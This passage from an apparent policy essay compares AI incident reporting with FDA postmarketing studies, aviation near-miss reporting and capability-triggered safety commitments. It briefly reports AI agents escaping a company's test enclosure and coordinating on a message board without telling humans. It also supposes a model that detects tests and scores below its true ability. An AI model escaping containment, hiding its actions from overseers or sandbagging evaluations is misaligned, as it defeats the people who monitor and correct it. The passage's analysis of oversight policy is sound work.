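Much of that gap comes from the method. The program counted how an incident came to light as one sign of compliance with Article 72, so a case caught by internal monitoring was already more likely to pass. The researchers also warn that 24 cases is a small sample and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

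Their percentages also imply, though they do not mention it, that outsiders found the problem first in more than half of the cases with signs of monitoring. Outsiders found about 24 of these cases first, and about 21 were detected internally. Some of the organisations in the first group may have started monitoring only afterwards, which a keyword search can't easily distinguish from earlier monitoring.

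"Non-compliant" here doesn't mean anyone broke the law. Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems and won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. By the researchers' count, the GDPR applied to only 219 of the 480 incidents. Newspapers may also fail to mention monitoring that took place, and the researchers have not yet checked the program's coding against expert judgement.

The larger problem for assessing early warning is that the database usually has no record of faults that companies notice and fix quickly. The study is good evidence that outsiders find most of the failures that become public, but it cannot show how many failures monitoring prevented.

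### Drug studies, required and voluntary

American drug regulation allows a more direct comparison between legal duties and promises. Since 2008, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to require certain studies of a drug after approving it, and companies also agree to some studies that no law requires. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports how many of these studies companies finished.

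| Measure | Required studies | Voluntary studies |
|---|---|---|
| Set in fiscal 2018 and since fulfilled | 35% (112 of 316) | 69% (69 of 100) |
| Still open, and on schedule in fiscal 2024 | 70% (1,147 of 1,636) | 80% (307 of 386) |

Drug companies seem to have been twice as good at completing voluntary studies as legally required ones, but the voluntary studies were easier to complete. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* (Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) examined drugs approved between 2009 and 2012. Only 33 of the 331 voluntary studies were new clinical trials, compared with 110 of the 437 required ones. Most of the voluntary studies fell into a mixed group that included tests of manufacturing and product quality, which don't usually involve recruiting hundreds of patients.

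The voluntary record looks much less impressive for harder work. Companies had to report progress on 27 of the voluntary trials. Wallach and colleagues could confirm by mid-2018 that 11 of these (41 per cent) were complete, and could find no up-to-date status for another nine. The completion rate is close to the 35 per cent for required studies set in 2018, although the required group also includes work other than trials.

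Completion rates vary widely depending on which studies and dates are chosen. A paper on drugs approved between 2016 and 2023 found that companies had completed the postmarketing studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them, according to *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. The paper did not separate required studies from voluntary ones. An older analysis, also covered by RAPS, found that 54 per cent of the studies required in 2009 and 2010 were complete after five or six years, though the FDA disputed its interpretation of the data. None of these figures shows that voluntary commitments generally work better than legal requirements, or that a legal duty ensures studies are completed.

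The FDA also requires yearly progress reports, which are a closer match for AI reporting laws. Of 750 reports due in fiscal 2024, 583 (78 per cent) arrived on time, 66 arrived late and 101 (13 per cent) did not arrive that year. The FDA has about 18,000 staff, a budget of about $8 billion and decades of experience. New York's AI office is unlikely to do as well at first.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A pill changes less often than an AI model, and it has a stated use and a known group of patients. The FDA mostly looks for harm to people who use a product, so its methods would not have caught an agent escaping from a company's own test. The Ada Lovelace Institute says even the FDA can miss unfamiliar risks that trials aren't designed to detect. A company can also finish a required study without anyone learning of a danger in time.

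### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation encourages candour by protecting people who report safety problems. Pilots and air traffic controllers can describe a near-miss to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System without fear of discipline, except in cases of gross negligence, according to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025). NASA runs the system on behalf of the aviation regulator, so a pilot's report goes first to an agency that can't take away the pilot's licence.

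Aviation incident reports can give early warning because they cover failures that have not yet hurt anyone. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly but an accident if it burns them first. An airline that studies the incident can replace the faulty wiring before anyone gets hurt. American state laws on frontier AI mostly require a report only after harm has occurred.

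*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal to improve the EU's incident reporting by separating reports from legal liability and setting up independent investigators. In American aviation, airlines fly the planes, one agency regulates them and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. According to *Beyond Training*, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them without that separation. AI has no such investigator. The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI with material the company gave them.

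The Ada Lovelace Institute cites an 83 per cent fall in the risk of death in air travel between 1998 and 2008, when traffic grew by 5 per cent a year, and says that monitoring and learning from incidents contributed. But aircraft, navigation equipment and training also improved in those years, so we cannot credit the whole fall to reporting.

Learning from incidents is also easier in aviation because airliners all do much the same thing, while people use AI in almost any setting. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack aviation's specialist investigators. Lessons from a chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders, for example, may be of little use to a bank.

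Pilots also have an unusually good reason to report problems honestly, because a crash could kill them too. An AI engineer in California is unlikely to be harmed if an agent shuts down a hospital in Ohio. Protecting individual engineers who report problems could still help, but Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. Sometimes the only witnesses are AI agents, and none of the hundreds that took part in the Hugging Face attack told a human about it.

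Confidentiality also has drawbacks. Stein and colleagues warn that where governments have offered full confidentiality for monitoring, commercial activity can conflict with public safety. A reasonable compromise would protect honest reports of near-misses from fines, publish the lessons without names, and keep penalties for companies that hide an incident. None of the American state laws offers quite this combination.

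### The evidence dilemma

When a warning is weak, governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI can change faster than researchers can establish what it does. Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may cause harm before they act.

Suppose a new type of agent has a 5 per cent chance of causing £1 billion of damage. Safeguards cost £20 million and would prevent 80 per cent of the damage if companies installed them now. If governments wait a year, they will know whether the danger is real, but the safeguards will then prevent only 30 per cent. The expected net benefit is £20 million from acting now and £14 million from waiting. Waiting avoids the cost of the safeguards if the danger isn't real, but loses most of the protection if it is.

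With a 2 per cent chance, the answer changes, because acting now loses £4 million on average and waiting gains £5.6 million. The break-even point is just under 4 per cent, and nobody can estimate the risk of a new kind of AI accident that precisely. Cheaper safeguards are worth installing at much lower probabilities. This is the best argument for starting with monitoring, which costs little compared with delaying a model and can show whether stronger measures are necessary.

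The history of the FDA includes both sides of the dilemma. Bills to strengthen drug regulation failed in Congress from 1930 to 1937. Then Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a toxic solvent that nobody had tested, killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress acted late but on strong evidence, requiring safety reviews before drugs could be sold.

In the 1960s, those powers allowed the FDA to refuse to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused deformities in about 20,000 children worldwide. The manufacturer had to show that the drug was safe, so the FDA didn't have to prove that it was dangerous. Under a rule like that, regulators default to caution when evidence is weak.

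Under the American AI laws, by contrast, a developer can release a model unless someone has grounds to stop it, so weak evidence usually means the release goes ahead. Reversing this would add costs. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that drug trials can cost tens of millions of dollars and that strict approval favours large companies. A frontier developer could easily afford that much, but a university that wanted to release an open model might not be able to.

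### Did Britain's capability trends change anything?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, came close to being a forecast. It drew on about two years of tests. Leading models could complete roughly half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

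This was a useful leading indicator. At that rate, models in July 2026 would have handled tasks nearly twice as long as models could in December 2025. Anyone planning a hacking test for that summer had good reason to expect more dangerous agents and to build stronger containment.

OpenAI's enclosure failed anyway. The trend in models' hacking skill could not have revealed that agents would use a message board to work together, or that staff would misread the alerts. The failure lay in how OpenAI handled the models. A better forecast of hacking skill would not have fixed that, but an evaluator inside the company might have.

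It is also hard to find a decision that anyone has publicly attributed to the trend. Officials may well have had the graphs in mind when Britain announced new money for cyber defence and the institute in October 2026. But the announcement came after that summer's security incidents, as a sceptic about foresight would predict.

The vulnerabilities that the institute finds in individual models are easier to act on than a graph that rises every eight months, because a developer can fix a named weakness before release. A minister who sees that graph has reason to worry but can't tell from it what to do.

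### Commitments that start at a set capability level

Companies can connect a warning to a decision by making the decision in advance, as they do with the if-then commitments in their safety frameworks. In the earlier probability example, such a commitment raises the chance of action because staff no longer have to persuade the company to act while a competitor is about to release something.

Voluntary monitoring has given early warning at least once. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough for its policy to require these protections, but it could no longer rule this out. It acted voluntarily and early, on weak evidence, though it still released the model. Anthropic has also rewritten its promises when they looked likely to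 become more burdensome, as it did with its promise to pause.

The capability level that triggers a commitment has to be low enough to leave time to prepare. The Ada Lovelace Institute says a good approval gate comes when a risk is identifiable but before it can spread. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and scores rise by 5 points a month. The company tests every three months, needs four months to build safeguards, and may underestimate a model's score by 5 points. In the worst case, seven months pass between the last reassuring test and the day the safeguards are ready, and scores rise by 35 points. The commitment therefore has to take effect at a score of 40 (80 − 35 − 5).

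If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the right trigger level falls to 5, which almost any model would reach. If the company builds the safeguards in advance, the level can be 60 when progress is 5 points a month and 45 when it is 10. Preparing early therefore helps much more than choosing the threshold carefully. But none of these levels is safe if a model detects the test and scores 30 points below its true ability.

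Preset commitments also cover only dangers that someone foresaw. No company appears to have had a threshold for agents that organise themselves on a message board. Incident reports are still needed to show which thresholds are missing.

The law can make these commitments harder to abandon, as California's does by holding large developers to their published frameworks. Auditors in Illinois will also check developers against commitments the developers wrote themselves. But a company can amend its framework, and a cautious lawyer will advise it to set a high threshold for requiring safeguards. A legislature could instead set the threshold itself, have an independent body do the testing, and let companies choose among safeguards that the body had checked. It would have to revise the threshold often, since a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be too easy by next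 summer.
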